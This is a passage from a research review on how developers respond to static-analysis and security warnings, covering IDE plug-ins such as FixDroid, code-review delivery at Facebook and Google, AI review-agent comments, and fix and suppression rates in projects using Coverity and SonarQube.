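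In the first experiment, 20 students and professionals looked at screenshots of warnings and decided whether each one was a real vulnerability. Some warnings had explanations from GPT-4, and others had the standard text from Qodana, a commercial analyser. Thirteen participants preferred GPT-4's explanations, but the explanations did not help people judge the warnings. People who began with GPT-4 were right 52% of the time with it and 56% with Qodana. For people who began with Qodana, the figures were 30% and 24%. Neither difference was significant. GPT-4 also sometimes explained a false positive as if it were a real problem.

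The team then redesigned the plug-in so that the model has to read the analyser's rule and search the project's code before writing its explanation. The new plug-in also gives a short summary first and more detail on request. In the second experiment, 24 people used both versions to examine warnings about a Java web application. Half of the ten warnings were false positives.

When a warning was real, participants described a correct fix 41% of the time with the new version and 19% with the old one. The new version multiplied the odds of a better fix by an estimated 2.6 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 7.09). The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the result is promising but inconclusive. Participants judged whether warnings were real about equally well with both versions, at 53% and 46%. Most ran out of time because they had 15 minutes for five warnings and took a median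 of 3.5 minutes on each.

This experiment is less informative about just-in-time warnings than FixDroid because participants reviewed code that somebody else had written and described fixes without having to make them work. Both versions also used a language model, so the comparison doesn't show whether a generated explanation is better than an ordinary one. *Enhancing Code Quality with Generative AI* (Chang and DeLozier, 2025) describes a planned experiment that would test this directly. One group of students at the US Naval Academy would debug code with standard warnings, and another would also get a model's explanation and suggested fix. Chang and DeLozier published the plan while still waiting for ethical approval.

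*From Detection to Prevention* (2026) describes a plug-in whose timing is closer to FixDroid's. It highlights security-critical code as the programmer types and adds explanations from a language model. Its developers have published only initial observations, including that the explanations could be generic or inconsistent.

### Changes in code and favourable opinions

People in the GPT-4 experiment liked the explanations but made no better decisions with them, so it matters what researchers measure. Many evaluations of these tools measure only opinions. Le, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2023), in *ArmorDroid*, had 41 people complete an encryption exercise with and without their Android Studio plug-in, but they report survey answers rather than the security of the code. In *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025), four security trainers evaluated an earlier version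 of Johnson and colleagues' plug-in. They considered 90% of the explanations accurate, but that does not show that a developer would act on them.

| Study | What people did | What people said |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues (FixDroid) | Wrote more secure code in two of three tasks | All 12 who remembered using a quick fix found it useful |
| Gorski and colleagues | Fixed 8 of 11 mistakes after a warning | Found the library no easier or harder to use |
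| Nguyen Quang Do and colleagues (Cheetah) | Fixed each leak faster | 12 of 17 preferred it for writing code |
| Nguyen, Derr and colleagues (Up2Dep) | Updated 84 libraries, with no comparison group | 80% of 60 comments called the warning correct and useful |
| Johnson and colleagues, second experiment | Described more correct fixes, though the result was inconclusive | Found the new version easier to use but no more trustworthy |
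| Le and colleagues (ArmorDroid) | Not reported | 71% said they used a quick fix |

Yetiştiren, Kang and Kim (2025), in *SWIRL*, tested a tool that groups similar batch warnings. Fourteen people used it to work out what uninteresting warnings had in common. The participants wrote more detailed descriptions and felt more confident than when they read the warnings one by one. The tool may help a team get through a long list of warnings, but the participants did not have to change any code.

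### Visible warnings with a usable fix

FixDroid and the modified PyCrypto had the clearest effects on security, and both made their warnings hard to miss. FixDroid's icon was far more noticeable than the highlighting. Everyone who received a PyCrypto warning noticed the red text, which appeared in the console just as they were checking whether their code worked.

Both tools also offered a specific repair. The best evidence that this matters comes from nine developers who read FixDroid's messages about encryption before it offered a quick fix for it. Only one wrote secure code, so for most of them the problem was knowing what to write instead. People did much better in the main experiment, after the researchers had added the quick fix. But the participants were different and the nine had no comparison group, so this evidence is only suggestive.

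A quick fix saves the programmer from having to understand the problem, so a bad one can do harm on a large scale. Quick fixes therefore need to be kept up to date, just like the rules. FixDroid recommends at least 1,000 rounds of processing when an app turns a password into an encryption key, and its quick fix sets exactly that number. A year later, Gorski and colleagues marked anything below 10,000 as insecure. FixDroid's replacement for ECB, `AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding`, is also outdated. ArmorDroid highlights that setting as vulnerable, so a developer with both plug-ins could apply FixDroid's fix and immediately get a warning from ArmorDroid.

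A change can also remove a warning but leave the weakness in place. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) call a patch a "fake fix" if it passes the ordinary tests but fails security tests. They compare people repairing vulnerabilities by hand and with a chatbot, and check the patches with hidden security tests. In a pilot with eight PhD students, two of 16 manual attempts were fake fixes, compared with none of 16 chatbot-assisted attempts. The pilot is too small to favour either method, but hidden tests would also be a good way to check quick fixes.

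The successful warnings were also nearly always right. FixDroid's participants worked on tasks that the researchers had chosen to match its rules, and PyCrypto's warnings appeared only when a program requested a weak setting. In Johnson and colleagues' second experiment, by contrast, half of the warnings were false, and people judged only about half of the warnings correctly. This fits the idea that false positives make warnings less useful, but none of these researchers varied only the number of false positives.

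### From a short task to daily work

Volunteers who install an unfamiliar plug-in for a stranger's research project are probably more interested in new tools than most developers, and perhaps more willing to follow the tools' advice. Gorski and colleagues found that their participants were more active on GitHub than the people they had invited. They also repeated part of an earlier experiment with PyCrypto. Even without warnings, their participants wrote more secure code than the earlier ones, so results can evidently vary a good deal depending on who takes part.

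The tasks also encouraged people to think about security. Gorski and colleagues asked participants to imagine an app for volunteers who document problems such as child labour and might have their devices seized. Both groups read this story, so it does not explain the difference between them, but it may have made participants more willing to act on a warning. A developer finishing a shopping app on a deadline might react differently.

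The encryption tasks were easier than real ones because neither FixDroid's nor PyCrypto's participants had to decrypt anything. After a switch from ECB to CBC, an app has to keep each message's starting value to read the message later. When a Java program only encrypts, the encryption library can generate this value, so FixDroid's one-click change could be enough to get both the mode and the starting value right. In a real notes app, the developer would still have to write more code after the click, and notes already saved in ECB mode would need converting.

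Novelty probably helped as well. Participants were new to the tools and saw only a few warnings. In daily work the same icon might appear hundreds of times, and people tend to stop noticing familiar warnings.

Some differences between the experiments and daily work may make the tools look less effective than they are. Nobody was going to use the participants' code, so they could ignore a warning without consequences. Developers working on their own apps have more reason to fix a vulnerability and more time to do it. FixDroid's comparison group also had Android Lint, so the experiment may understate the benefit of FixDroid over having no warnings.

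The measured fix rates are a poor guide to what a company should expect after installing such a plug-in. To get a better estimate, researchers would need to switch warnings on and off at random in developers' own projects for several months, and record which warnings developers ignored and which they fixed. Gorski and colleagues planned a large field experiment on how developers' responses change as they get used to the warnings.

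## Warnings delivered at code review

Large companies have records of how developers respond to warnings on code they intend to release. The best-known figures come from Facebook, where developers fixed about 70% of the warnings that an analyser posted during code review, but almost none of those they received in a list.

### From a submitted change to a comment

The analyser was Infer, which looks for bugs that can crash an app or waste its memory. Suppose a programmer adds two lines to the notes app:

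```
Note note = findNote(id);
show(note.getTitle());
```

If no note has that `id`, `findNote` returns `null`, Java's marker for "no object", and the second line crashes the app. To catch this, the analyser must work out what `findNote` can return, and that function may be in another file. *Moving Fast with Software Verification* (Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues, 2015) explains how Infer does this without analysing millions of lines for every change. Each night it analyses the whole codebase, which could take more than four hours, and stores a summary of what each function needs to run safely and what it produces. When a programmer submits a change, Infer reanalyses only the modified functions and those that depend on them, and uses the stored summaries for the rest. Facebook wanted the comments to appear within ten minutes on average.

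Infer also has to leave out problems that existed before the change. Suppose the file already had warnings at lines 40 and 90, and the programmer inserts the two new lines at line 10. The old warnings move to lines 42 and 92, and a new one appears at line 11. Infer gives each warning a fingerprint based on the bug type and the parts of the message that don't depend on the bug's position. Two of the three fingerprints match old ones, so a bot comments only on line 11.

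Google's system, Tricorder, runs many analysers, including Android Lint. It runs them in stages (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, *Tricorder*, 2015). Some analysers need only the text of the changed files and can start at once, while others wait for a list of the programs that the change affects, or for the compiler. By default, Tricorder shows most warnings only on lines the programmer changed. This filter is simpler than Infer's comparison, but it can hide new problems. If a programmer deletes the only line that uses a variable, the unchanged line that creates the variable becomes pointless. Google therefore shows warnings about unused variables on unchanged lines too.

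### Infer's results at Facebook

Facebook first ran Infer every night on its whole Android codebase. Infer's developers reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the programmers who seemed best able to fix them. The programmers acted on almost none, although the Infer team believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false. When the team had Infer comment on submitted changes instead, the fix rate rose to over 70%. In his talk *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, Peter O'Hearn, one of Infer's developers, dates this "stark lesson" to 2014 and says that the analysis was the same both times.

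The result surprised the Infer team but not Facebook's other programmers, who offered two explanations. One was that a programmer who receives a warning about unrelated code has to put the current problem aside and recall how the other code works. During review, the programmer is already thinking about the code in question. The other was that it is hard to find the right person for an old problem. Whoever wrote the code may have left the company, and someone who knows it may be working on something else. A warning about a new change goes to the person who has just written it.

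Chance does not plausibly explain the difference, even though so few warnings came from the list. If programmers had fixed none of 25 warnings, a 95% confidence interval for the fix rate would run from 0% to about 14%, far below 70%. But Facebook did not randomly assign warnings to the two forms of delivery, and the two forms differed in more than timing.

The warnings from the list concerned older code. By the time code is in use, testing and review have usually exposed its most serious bugs, so those that remain tend to matter less. In *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018) call this the "survivor effect". They surveyed programmers who had encountered the same kinds of problem in new or existing code. Programmers considered 74% of the problems real when the compiler reported them in new code, compared with 21% when they were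 sent a fix for code already in the codebase.

Old code also takes more work to repair. A programmer with an open change can add a missing check to it, but fixing old code means preparing, testing and submitting a separate change. The reviewer's presence also adds social pressure to make the fix.

Infer was also changing. Calcagno and colleagues write that they adjusted it in response to feedback and began with a few kinds of bug to build trust, so its warnings may have been clearer or more relevant by the time they appeared in review, even if the share of false ones stayed the same. Finally, Facebook counted a warning as acted on at review if the programmer updated the change and the warning disappeared, which would include cases where the programmer rewrote the code for another reason.

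A company that moves its warnings from a list to code review would get most of these advantages together, so the comparison is still useful for deciding where to show warnings. The comparison is weaker evidence that task switching and finding the right person were the main reasons.

### Evidence from other deployments

Posting warnings at review is not enough, as Google found with FindBugs, an analyser for Java that it tried three times to introduce. Few engineers visited the first version, a web page listing the problems. Next, a small team filed reports about the most important ones, and in May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on FindBugs warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and fixed 640, or 16%. Google then posted the warnings as review comments, but so many were unwanted that developers lost confidence in the tool. Google dropped this version in 2011.

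Lists of warnings can also work if they go to security engineers. Facebook's security engineers regularly go through lists from Zoncolan, an analyser that follows untrusted data through the company's web code. Of the severe problems Facebook fixed with Zoncolan's help in one six-month period, 122 came from the lists and 211 from warnings at code review. Finding and passing on such problems is part of a security engineer's job, so a warning about old code doesn't interrupt other work.

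*Case Study on Data-driven Deployment of Program Analysis* (Ljungberg, Åkerman and colleagues, 2021) provides a closer comparison. The researchers built a system like Tricorder for a company with more than 3,000 employees and ran it for eight weeks. The code review software could not hide warnings on unchanged lines, so programmers saw these as well as warnings on the lines they had changed. The researchers estimate that programmers fixed 28.9% of the warnings on changed lines (513 of 1,778) and 5.0% of those on unchanged lines.

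Here the same tools delivered both kinds of warning to the same people at the same time, so differences in tool, audience or timing can't explain the gap. Programmers seem to leave most old problems alone even when they are looking at the right file. In a small survey, one programmer agreed with every comment on a change but ignored them all, because they thought repairs to unrelated code belonged in a separate change. The gap may still exaggerate the effect of showing warnings only on changed lines. Programmers often edit those lines again during review anyway, and the researchers' method counts a warning as fixed if the programmer deletes the code.

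### How Google withdraws unpopular rules

Google makes a check stop the build only if it practically never produces unwanted warnings. Tricorder handles checks that are less certain, and it has a way to find out which ones annoy people. Each comment has a "Not useful" button. Reviewers can also click "Please fix" to ask the author to deal with the warning, and if the analyser offers a quick fix, the author can click "Apply fix". Google calculates a rate for each analyser from these clicks:

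$$\text{not-useful rate} = \frac{\text{Not useful}}{\text{Not useful} + \text{Please fix} + \text{Apply fix}}$$

In 2015, an analyser with a rate of 10% or more went on probation, and its author had to show progress. Google could switch it off immediately if the rate was above 25%. By 2018, the Tricorder team was disabling analysers above 10% until their authors improved them, though it rarely had to disable one permanently. Sadowski and colleagues say one of them chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", but they found that it suited developers.

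Sometimes a rule is right and only its message needs to change. One rule warned when programmers passed too many values to a text-formatting function that accepted only the placeholder `%s`. About once a week, someone who had used a different placeholder complained that the rule had miscounted. The complaints stopped after the team added to the message that the function accepted only `%s`.

Google also stopped letting individual developers hide the results of particular analysers in code review. Developers immediately complained, which revealed faults that had gone unnoticed because people hid the results. For example, the C++ linter was also checking Objective-C files. The HTML linter was so rarely helpful that Google switched it off.

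The overall not-useful rate was about 5% in late 2014, but it was based only on clicks, so it doesn't show how many warnings developers fixed. On an average day Tricorder produced about 93,000 results, and people clicked "Please fix" on 716 and "Not useful" on 48, about 0.8% of the results in total. Tricorder hid most of the rest because they concerned unchanged lines, and Google could not measure how many of the others anyone saw. A developer who reads a warning and moves on without clicking doesn't affect the rate, although Google defines such a warning as an effective false positive. Many developers also fix problems in their own editor without clicking.

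Ljungberg and colleagues had the same difficulty. One of their linters, Flake8, received no clicks, yet programmers apparently fixed 163 of its warnings. Two people made about half of the "Not useful" clicks. Clicks are a good way to find rules that irritate people, but they can't replace a count of fixes.

### How dropping rules raises the fix rate

Withdrawing unpopular rules also changes the average fix rate, even if every developer behaves exactly as before. Suppose a team uses two rules:

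| Rule | Warnings | Fixes | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible crash | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Line too long | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Both together | 200 | 70 | 35% |

If the team drops the rule about long lines, its fix rate jumps from 35% to 60%. Developers still fix 60 of every 100 possible crashes, and the total number of fixes falls from 70 to 60. In general, if rule *i* produces $n_i$ warnings and developers fix a share $f_i$ of them, the overall fix rate is

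$$F = \frac{\sum_i n_i f_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

Dropping any rule with a fix rate below *F* raises *F*.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had a similar experience with a review tool built on language models. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how one model looks for violations of 219 rules and a second filters out comments that seem wrong. The company tracks how often programmers who have seen a comment later edit any of the lines it refers to. For code written in Go, they did so after about 15% of comments in the first ten weeks, and after about 20% once the team had expanded its Go rules to 73. The team began removing weak rules in week 14, and by week 18 the figure was 26.7%. For comments by human reviewers at ByteDance, it was 35% to 46%.

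The researchers attribute the rise after week 14 to the removal of rules, and some of it must be arithmetic, since dropping a category with a low edit rate raises the average even if programmers' behaviour doesn't change. In the researchers' figures, comments about unexplained numbers in the code made up 21% of the total, and programmers edited the lines after only 19% of them. Removing this category would raise the overall average from about 23.5% to 24.7%.

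Removing rules can also change developers' behaviour. ByteDance's developers tended to ignore all the comments when there were too many, so a shorter list may get more attention. A team can separate the two effects by tracking the fix rate for only the rules it keeps. In the example above, if the fix rate for possible crashes stays at 60% after the other rule is removed, the overall rate has improved only because that rule is no longer counted. If it rises to 70%, developers may be paying more attention.

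A low fix rate is a poor reason to drop a security rule. At ByteDance, programmers edited the code after 32% of comments about spelling mistakes but only 12% of those about SQL injection. The second figure is uncertain because such comments were rare. Still, a team that ranked its rules by this measure alone would keep the spelling rule and drop the SQL injection rule. ByteDance also considers whether a rule's comments are correct, but it may still remove a correct rule that developers ignore. For a serious vulnerability, it would be better to improve the message or send the warning to a security engineer, as Facebook does.

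The fix rates companies publish therefore depend on which rules they chose to keep as well as on how their developers behave. A company that enabled every rule of an ordinary linter at code review should expect a much lower fix rate than Infer's 70%.

### Review comments written by AI agents

Coding agents can now review changes without a fixed list of rules. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 review comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 Python projects on GitHub. After leaving out comments that only an AI agent had dealt with, the researchers could label 53,086, and they counted 37,512 of these (71%) as useful.

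This is close to Infer's 70%, but it measures something else. Each review comment on GitHub starts a thread, which people can mark as resolved. Cynthia and colleagues counted a comment as useful if a person had marked its thread as resolved or had replied that the problem was fixed. They did not check whether the code had changed. A developer may resolve a thread after fixing the code, after deciding that the comment is wrong, or just to tidy up. The researchers acknowledge that some resolved comments may not have been useful.

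The label "unresolved" can also be wrong. The researchers read 470 unresolved threads in which a developer had replied. In 114 of them (24%), the developer had accepted the comment, often with a reply such as "Done". In another 112, the developer explained that the code was deliberate, and in 67 the comment was wrong. For example, one agent warned about a possible problem with an input, and the developer replied that the code already handled it four lines earlier. These threads may not be typical, because only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments had received any reply.

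Other measurements suggest that the fix rate is lower than 71%. At ByteDance, even human reviewers' comments led to edits less than half the time, although the company's programmers and rules may differ from those of open-source projects. Cynthia and colleagues also cite research by Goldman and colleagues (2025) in which developers left 60–70% of language models' comments unresolved. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites evidence that AI comments on human code lead to changes less often than human comments do.

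In Cynthia and colleagues' data, the strongest positive predictor of a useful comment was an inline code suggestion, replacement code that the author can apply directly on GitHub. Developers resolved 75.5% of comments with a suggestion and 64.6% of those without. After adjusting for features such as length and clarity, the researchers estimate that a suggestion multiplied the odds of resolution by 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.56 to 1.68).

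The agents may have offered suggestions mainly for simple problems, which developers would have been more likely to deal with anyway. The difference persists among comments about faulty behaviour (74.4% compared with 61.3%) and comments about readability and design (76.1% compared with 67.0%), but each group contains both easy and hard problems.

The whole statistical model also predicts poorly. Given one useful comment and one that developers did not accept, it ranks the useful one higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model therefore leaves out most of what determines a developer's response, such as whether the comment was correct or how well the agent understood the project.

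*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) supports the finding about suggestions with evidence from changes in the code. The study examined more than 22,000 comments by 16 AI review tools in 178 projects, using a language model to help judge whether developers had addressed each one. Concise comments that contained code were more likely to lead to a change, as were comments that a developer had requested by starting the tool manually.

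## Why many warnings stay unfixed

Facebook's programmers fixed about 70% of Infer's warnings at code review. Developers in other projects fix far fewer, according to databases containing years of analyser warnings.

One such analyser is Coverity, a commercial product that is free for open-source projects. In *How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?*, Imtiaz, Murphy and Williams followed 39,495 Coverity warnings in five large projects. Each project had used Coverity for at least five years and confirmed that its developers monitor the warnings.

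| Project | Warnings | Disappeared | Fixed | Median days until fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux (operating system) | 17,133 | 60.3% | 36.7% | 245 |
| Firefox (web browser) | 12,945 | 73.6% | 48.4% | 124 |
| Samba (file and printer sharing) | 4,186 | 73.0% | 27.4% | 39.5 |
| Kodi (home media player) | 2,325 | 66.2% | 49.5% | 36 |
| oVirt (virtual machine manager) | 2,906 | 44.8% | 31.3% | 96 |

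The median project fixed 36.7% of its warnings and took 96 days to do so, although the typical fix changed only two to seven lines in the affected file. One explanation is that developers fix the easy warnings and leave the hard ones. Imtiaz and colleagues doubt this, because fixes were also small for warnings that developers had labelled as bugs, presumably before estimating the work. But this check also covers only fixed warnings, and the unfixed ones may need larger changes.

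Developers fix a much smaller share of the warnings from SonarQube, another popular analyser. *Automatically Fixing Static Analysis Tools Violations* (Marcilio, 2019) reports that they had fixed 8.77% of 421,976 warnings from 246 Java projects at two open-source foundations and two Brazilian government bodies. Imtiaz and colleagues cite the same research for an average of 13%. Both figures can be right if the 13% is an average of separate rates. For example, if one project fixes 5 of 10 warnings and another fixes 50 of 990, the average of their rates is about 28%, but together they have fixed 5.5% of the warnings.

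Coverity concentrates on security and reliability, while SonarQube also reports many code smells and minor issues, so the gap between the two analysers isn't evidence that Coverity's users are more diligent. Fix rates also vary widely between rules within one project. In oVirt, developers fixed 91% of Coverity's warnings about bad casts, which treat an object as the wrong type, but under 2% of those about useless calls.

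Both rates are higher than most of those found when researchers themselves run an analyser on old versions of projects whose developers may never have used it. Imtiaz and colleagues cite one such study of 730 Java projects, in which less than 1% of FindBugs warnings led to a fix, and another in which bug fixes removed 6% to 9% of the warnings from three tools. Using an analyser therefore probably leads to more fixes, but the projects and rules differ too much for a firm estimate.

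The claim that developers in 30 Java projects never addressed 56% of security warnings is also unreliable. Wienczkowski (2026) makes it in *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* and credits it to *An Empirical Study of Security Warnings from Static Application Security Testing Tools* (Aloraini, Nagappan and colleagues, 2019), but that study examined 116 C++ projects.

### Warnings that disappear without a fix

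Coverity marks a warning as "fixed" when a new scan no longer finds it. Suppose it has warned that the notes app will crash if `findNote` returns `null`. A developer can make the warning disappear by adding a check for `null`, but also by deleting the whole screen, excluding the file from the analysis or switching off the rule. An update to Coverity can also remove it. Even renaming the file is enough, because Coverity then closes the old warning and opens an identical one under the new name.

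Imtiaz and colleagues compared the warnings with each project's record of code changes. For every warning that had disappeared, they found the last scan that reported it and the first that didn't. They counted a fix only if someone had changed the affected file between those two scans, without deleting it or adding a suppression. This made the biggest difference for Samba, whose fix rate would be 73.0% instead of 27.4% if every disappearance counted as a fix.

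The researchers also removed four batches of warnings that had appeared and disappeared together. The largest was in Linux, where one scan reported 18,016 "parse errors" and the next scan, on the same day, reported none of them. Including this batch would raise the share of Linux warnings that disappeared from 60% to 81%, although no developer had repaired anything.

Their method can still count an unrelated edit to the right file as a fix, and it can miss a real fix made in a different file. The researchers checked 125 of the changes they had identified as fixes, and the developers' descriptions confirmed 91. The descriptions of the other 34 didn't mention the problem, so those changes may or may not have been fixes. The researchers also couldn't determine why 1,870 warnings had disappeared in Samba, and some of those may have been fixed.

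### False positives

False positives are usually among the main reasons developers give researchers for leaving warnings unfixed. Brittany Johnson, Yoonki Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* All 20 thought the tools were useful, but false positives and the way the tools present warnings put them off. Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold (2024) reviewed 89 papers, most from 2019 to 2023, in *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*. More than two-thirds of the papers mentioned false positives as a problem for developers, nearly twice as many as mentioned poor output, the next most common complaint.

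The review counts how many papers mention a problem. That count is a weak guide to how often the problem stops developers from fixing warnings, because researchers read each other's work and can easily repeat a well-known complaint in an introduction.

Coverity's database provides more direct evidence, because developers can label a warning as a false positive. They did this for 44% of warnings in oVirt, more than they fixed, and for between 2.5% and 7.4% in the other four projects. These figures are minimums, because developers often dismiss a warning without labelling it. In Linux, only 15% of warnings had any label from a developer. False positives clearly explain many of oVirt's unfixed warnings, but the labels don't account for most of those in the other projects.

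### What developers suppress

Suppressions are another source of evidence, because a developer who suppresses a warning has usually made a decision about it. In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) searched 1,425 Java projects that used FindBugs or its successor, SpotBugs. Developers had suppressed warnings through a settings file in 168 projects and through annotations in the code in 91. Two of the researchers read random samples of 368 and 340 suppressions and the relevant code, and assigned a reason to each suppression.

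| Reason | Settings files | Annotations |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | 5% | 4% |
| Wrong assumption by the tool | 40% | 34% |
| Test code | 7% | 16% |
| Code outside the scope of the analysis, such as generated files | 21% | 11% |
| Real problem, easy to fix | 14% | 28% |
| Real problem, needs major changes | 13% | 6% |

The researchers classified 4–5% of these suppressions as false positives, a term they used only for cases where the tool had misidentified the pattern. If the pattern was present but harmless, they put the warning under "wrong assumption", so the low figure doesn't necessarily contradict the interviews.

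FindBugs, for example, warns if a Java class has its own `equals` method, which decides whether two objects count as equal, but no matching `hashCode` method, which some collections use to look objects up. If the program never looks up its objects that way, nothing goes wrong, and many developers would call the warning a false positive even though the class matches the pattern. The combined share of the two categories is 45% in settings files and 38% in annotations.

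Studies also define false warnings differently. Sajadi and colleagues included many warnings about test code among CodeQL's false warnings, while Liargkovas and colleagues put such warnings in a separate category. The headline percentages alone could make FindBugs look far more accurate than CodeQL, but much of the difference may come from how the studies classified warnings.

The last two rows of the table are more worrying because they suggest that 27% of the suppressions in settings files and 34% of those in annotations hid real problems that developers had put off. Many of these problems needed only a small change. However, the researchers inferred these reasons from the code without asking the developers. Suppressed warnings are also a special group, because most developers who ignore a warning don't leave a record.

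Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, looked to the people who had written the code to explain why warnings were suppressed. They collected 207 explanations from descriptions of code changes, emails from 11 developers and reports by students, and filled some gaps by examining the code themselves. Common reasons included false positives, unsuitable settings and misleading messages.

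They also found 7,357 suppressions in 46 Python projects, about one for every 900 lines of code. More than a third concerned conventions such as naming, and only 39 concerned security vulnerabilities. Developers in this sample rarely suppressed security warnings, but this could be because the linter seldom warns about security.

Suppressions can stay in the code after the problem they were meant for is gone. In ten projects that Hu and colleagues studied closely, 952 of 1,873 suppressions (50.8%) no longer hid anything. For example, a developer might suppress a warning about a badly named class, later rename the class and forget to remove the suppression.

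An old suppression can also hide a new problem. Suppose the developer of the notes app gets the false ECB warning about an RSA cipher and suppresses the rule for the whole class. A year later, a colleague adds `Cipher.getInstance("AES")` to the same class and sees no warning. Hu and colleagues traced 1,537 suppressions over time and found 59 that later hid additional warnings, at least 184 in total. A suppression on a single line is less likely to hide new warnings than one that covers a class or file.

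### Unclear messages and missing fixes

A developer who doesn't understand a warning can't tell whether it is a false positive. Some of the suppressions that Hu and colleagues examined came from developers who had misread the message, so correct warnings may be suppressed along with false ones. Wadhams and colleagues describe security analysers that write their results to files thousands of lines long, in formats meant for other programs. Developers have to search these files to find even an accurate warning.

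Some warnings also require knowledge that a team doesn't have. Vassallo, Panichella and colleagues surveyed 42 developers and interviewed 11 professionals for *Context Is King*. One interviewee, a software architect, pointed out that people need some knowledge to understand a warning about SQL injection. This may be one reason ByteDance's programmers acted on so few comments about SQL injection.

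Even a developer who understands the problem may not want to spend time fixing it. Marcilio's research is a good test of how much this matters. He wrote SpongeBugs, a program that generates fixes for violations of 11 common SonarQube rules, and submitted about 920 of these fixes to 12 established open-source projects that used SonarQube. The maintainers accepted 84%, almost all of them without changes.

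These projects had left the warnings open but were willing to accept fixes that someone else had written. So for most of these warnings, the obstacle can't have been that the maintainers thought the code was already right. In Marcilio's survey of 18 developers, two-thirds said they never or rarely used a tool that fixes warnings automatically.

The result is less likely to apply to difficult security problems. Marcilio chose rules that developers often fix anyway, and first asked the projects whether they would welcome the changes. A maintainer can check a simplified line of code in seconds, whereas a new encryption mode may require converting users' existing data. Accepting a ready-made fix also doesn't mean that the maintainer considered the problem important.

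### Low perceived importance

In Marcilio's survey, more than 80% of the developers agreed that analysers' warnings are relevant to improving software. This is compatible with a fix rate below 9%, because developers can value a tool and still have more urgent work than fixing most of its warnings.

When Vassallo and colleagues asked developers how they decide which warnings to look at, severity accounted for between a third and half of the answers, depending on the stage of work. Team policy came next. But in four of the five Coverity projects, developers did not fix severe warnings any sooner than minor ones. Only Kodi showed a clear difference, with a median fix time of 2 days for the most severe warnings and 416 days for the least severe.

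The mismatch may arise partly because Coverity assigns severity by type of problem, regardless of how much the particular code matters. A resource leak, in which a program fails to release a resource such as an open file, counts as severe even in a tool that runs for two seconds and exits. The developers' own judgements were a better guide to how quickly they fixed warnings. In Linux, Firefox and Kodi, they fixed warnings they had labelled as bugs significantly faster than other warnings, although in Samba the bug-labelled warnings took longer.

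How important a warning seems also depends on what the developer is doing. Vassallo and colleagues report that 71% of developers pay attention to different warnings in different situations. While writing code, they look mostly at warnings about structure and logic, and while reviewing a colleague's change, they look at those about style and redundant code. When an automatic build combines everyone's work, they concentrate on warnings about error handling. A warning that someone ignores in the editor may get attention later. But three-quarters of those who answered a question about their settings kept them the same at every stage, so they presumably see many warnings when they don't want them.

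Only about 25 participants answered the questions about attention, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about half to almost nine in ten. Self-reports also have limits. Participants said they rarely ignore warnings, but the SonarQube and Coverity records suggest that most warnings go unfixed. The participants may be unusually careful, or they may not count a warning as ignored if they looked at it and decided to do nothing.

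### Habituation

Another possible reason is habituation, the tendency to pay less attention to something the more often one encounters it. Imtiaz and colleagues cite the 2013 interviews and earlier research to suggest that developers can learn to ignore an analyser altogether if it produces too many unhelpful warnings. Wadhams and colleagues describe a similar decline in some of the papers they reviewed, where a team sets up a tool, finds it tiresome to maintain and uses it less and less until it no longer serves its purpose.

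None of these researchers measured habituation, and the decline they describe may instead be a reasonable response to inaccurate rules. If 19 of a rule's first 20 warnings are false, a developer has good reason to skip the twenty-first, but might still read warnings from a more accurate rule. Habituation would reduce attention even to a rule that is always right.

The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If developers have learned to distrust a rule, its makers can regain their trust by making it more accurate. If developers have simply stopped noticing the highlight, greater accuracy won't help much unless it also reduces the number of warnings or comes with a more noticeable display.

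An experiment could separate the two by showing some developers many correct warnings and others only a few, then testing how each group responds to the same new one. Project records can't separate them, because a warning left open for 245 days looks the same in the database whether developers saw it every week and stopped noticing it or nobody opened the report.

### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

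Another view is that developers are right to ignore many warnings, even correct ones, because the problems rarely cause harm. Unlike the reasons above, this one does not involve a failure of the tool or the developer.

A simple calculation makes this view more precise. Let *c* be the time it takes to read a warning, *q* the chance that it is correct and *f* the time needed for a fix. If the developer leaves a real problem alone, let *p* be the chance that it causes harm and *H* the cost of that harm, measured in working time. Reading the warning and fixing any real problem is worthwhile on average if

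$$q\,(pH - f) > c$$

Suppose reading a warning takes 5 minutes, fixing a real problem takes 30, and half of the warnings are correct. Acting on the warnings is then worthwhile only if the expected harm from a real problem, *pH*, is more than 40 minutes of work. If one real problem in a hundred ever causes harm, that harm must amount to at least 67 hours of work. If only 5% of the warnings are correct, the threshold rises to about 217 hours. So a team can reasonably ignore a rule that is often wrong or concerns trivial problems, and still act on one about stolen passwords.

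There is some evidence that *p* is low for ordinary warnings. Trautsch, Herbold and Grabowski (2023) compared code changes that introduced bugs with other changes and found a negligible difference in the density of warnings. A file full of warnings about style and good practice is therefore not much more likely to contain a new bug. But this result is an average over many kinds of warnings, so it could easily miss a few valuable rules.

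During Google's FindBugs week in 2009, engineers reviewed warnings about code that was already in use. They fixed only 16% of the warnings they reviewed but filed bug reports for 44%. *The Google FindBugs Fixit* (Ayewah and Pugh, 2010) found that the engineers had marked most of the problems for fixing, but few of these seemed to be causing serious trouble in production.

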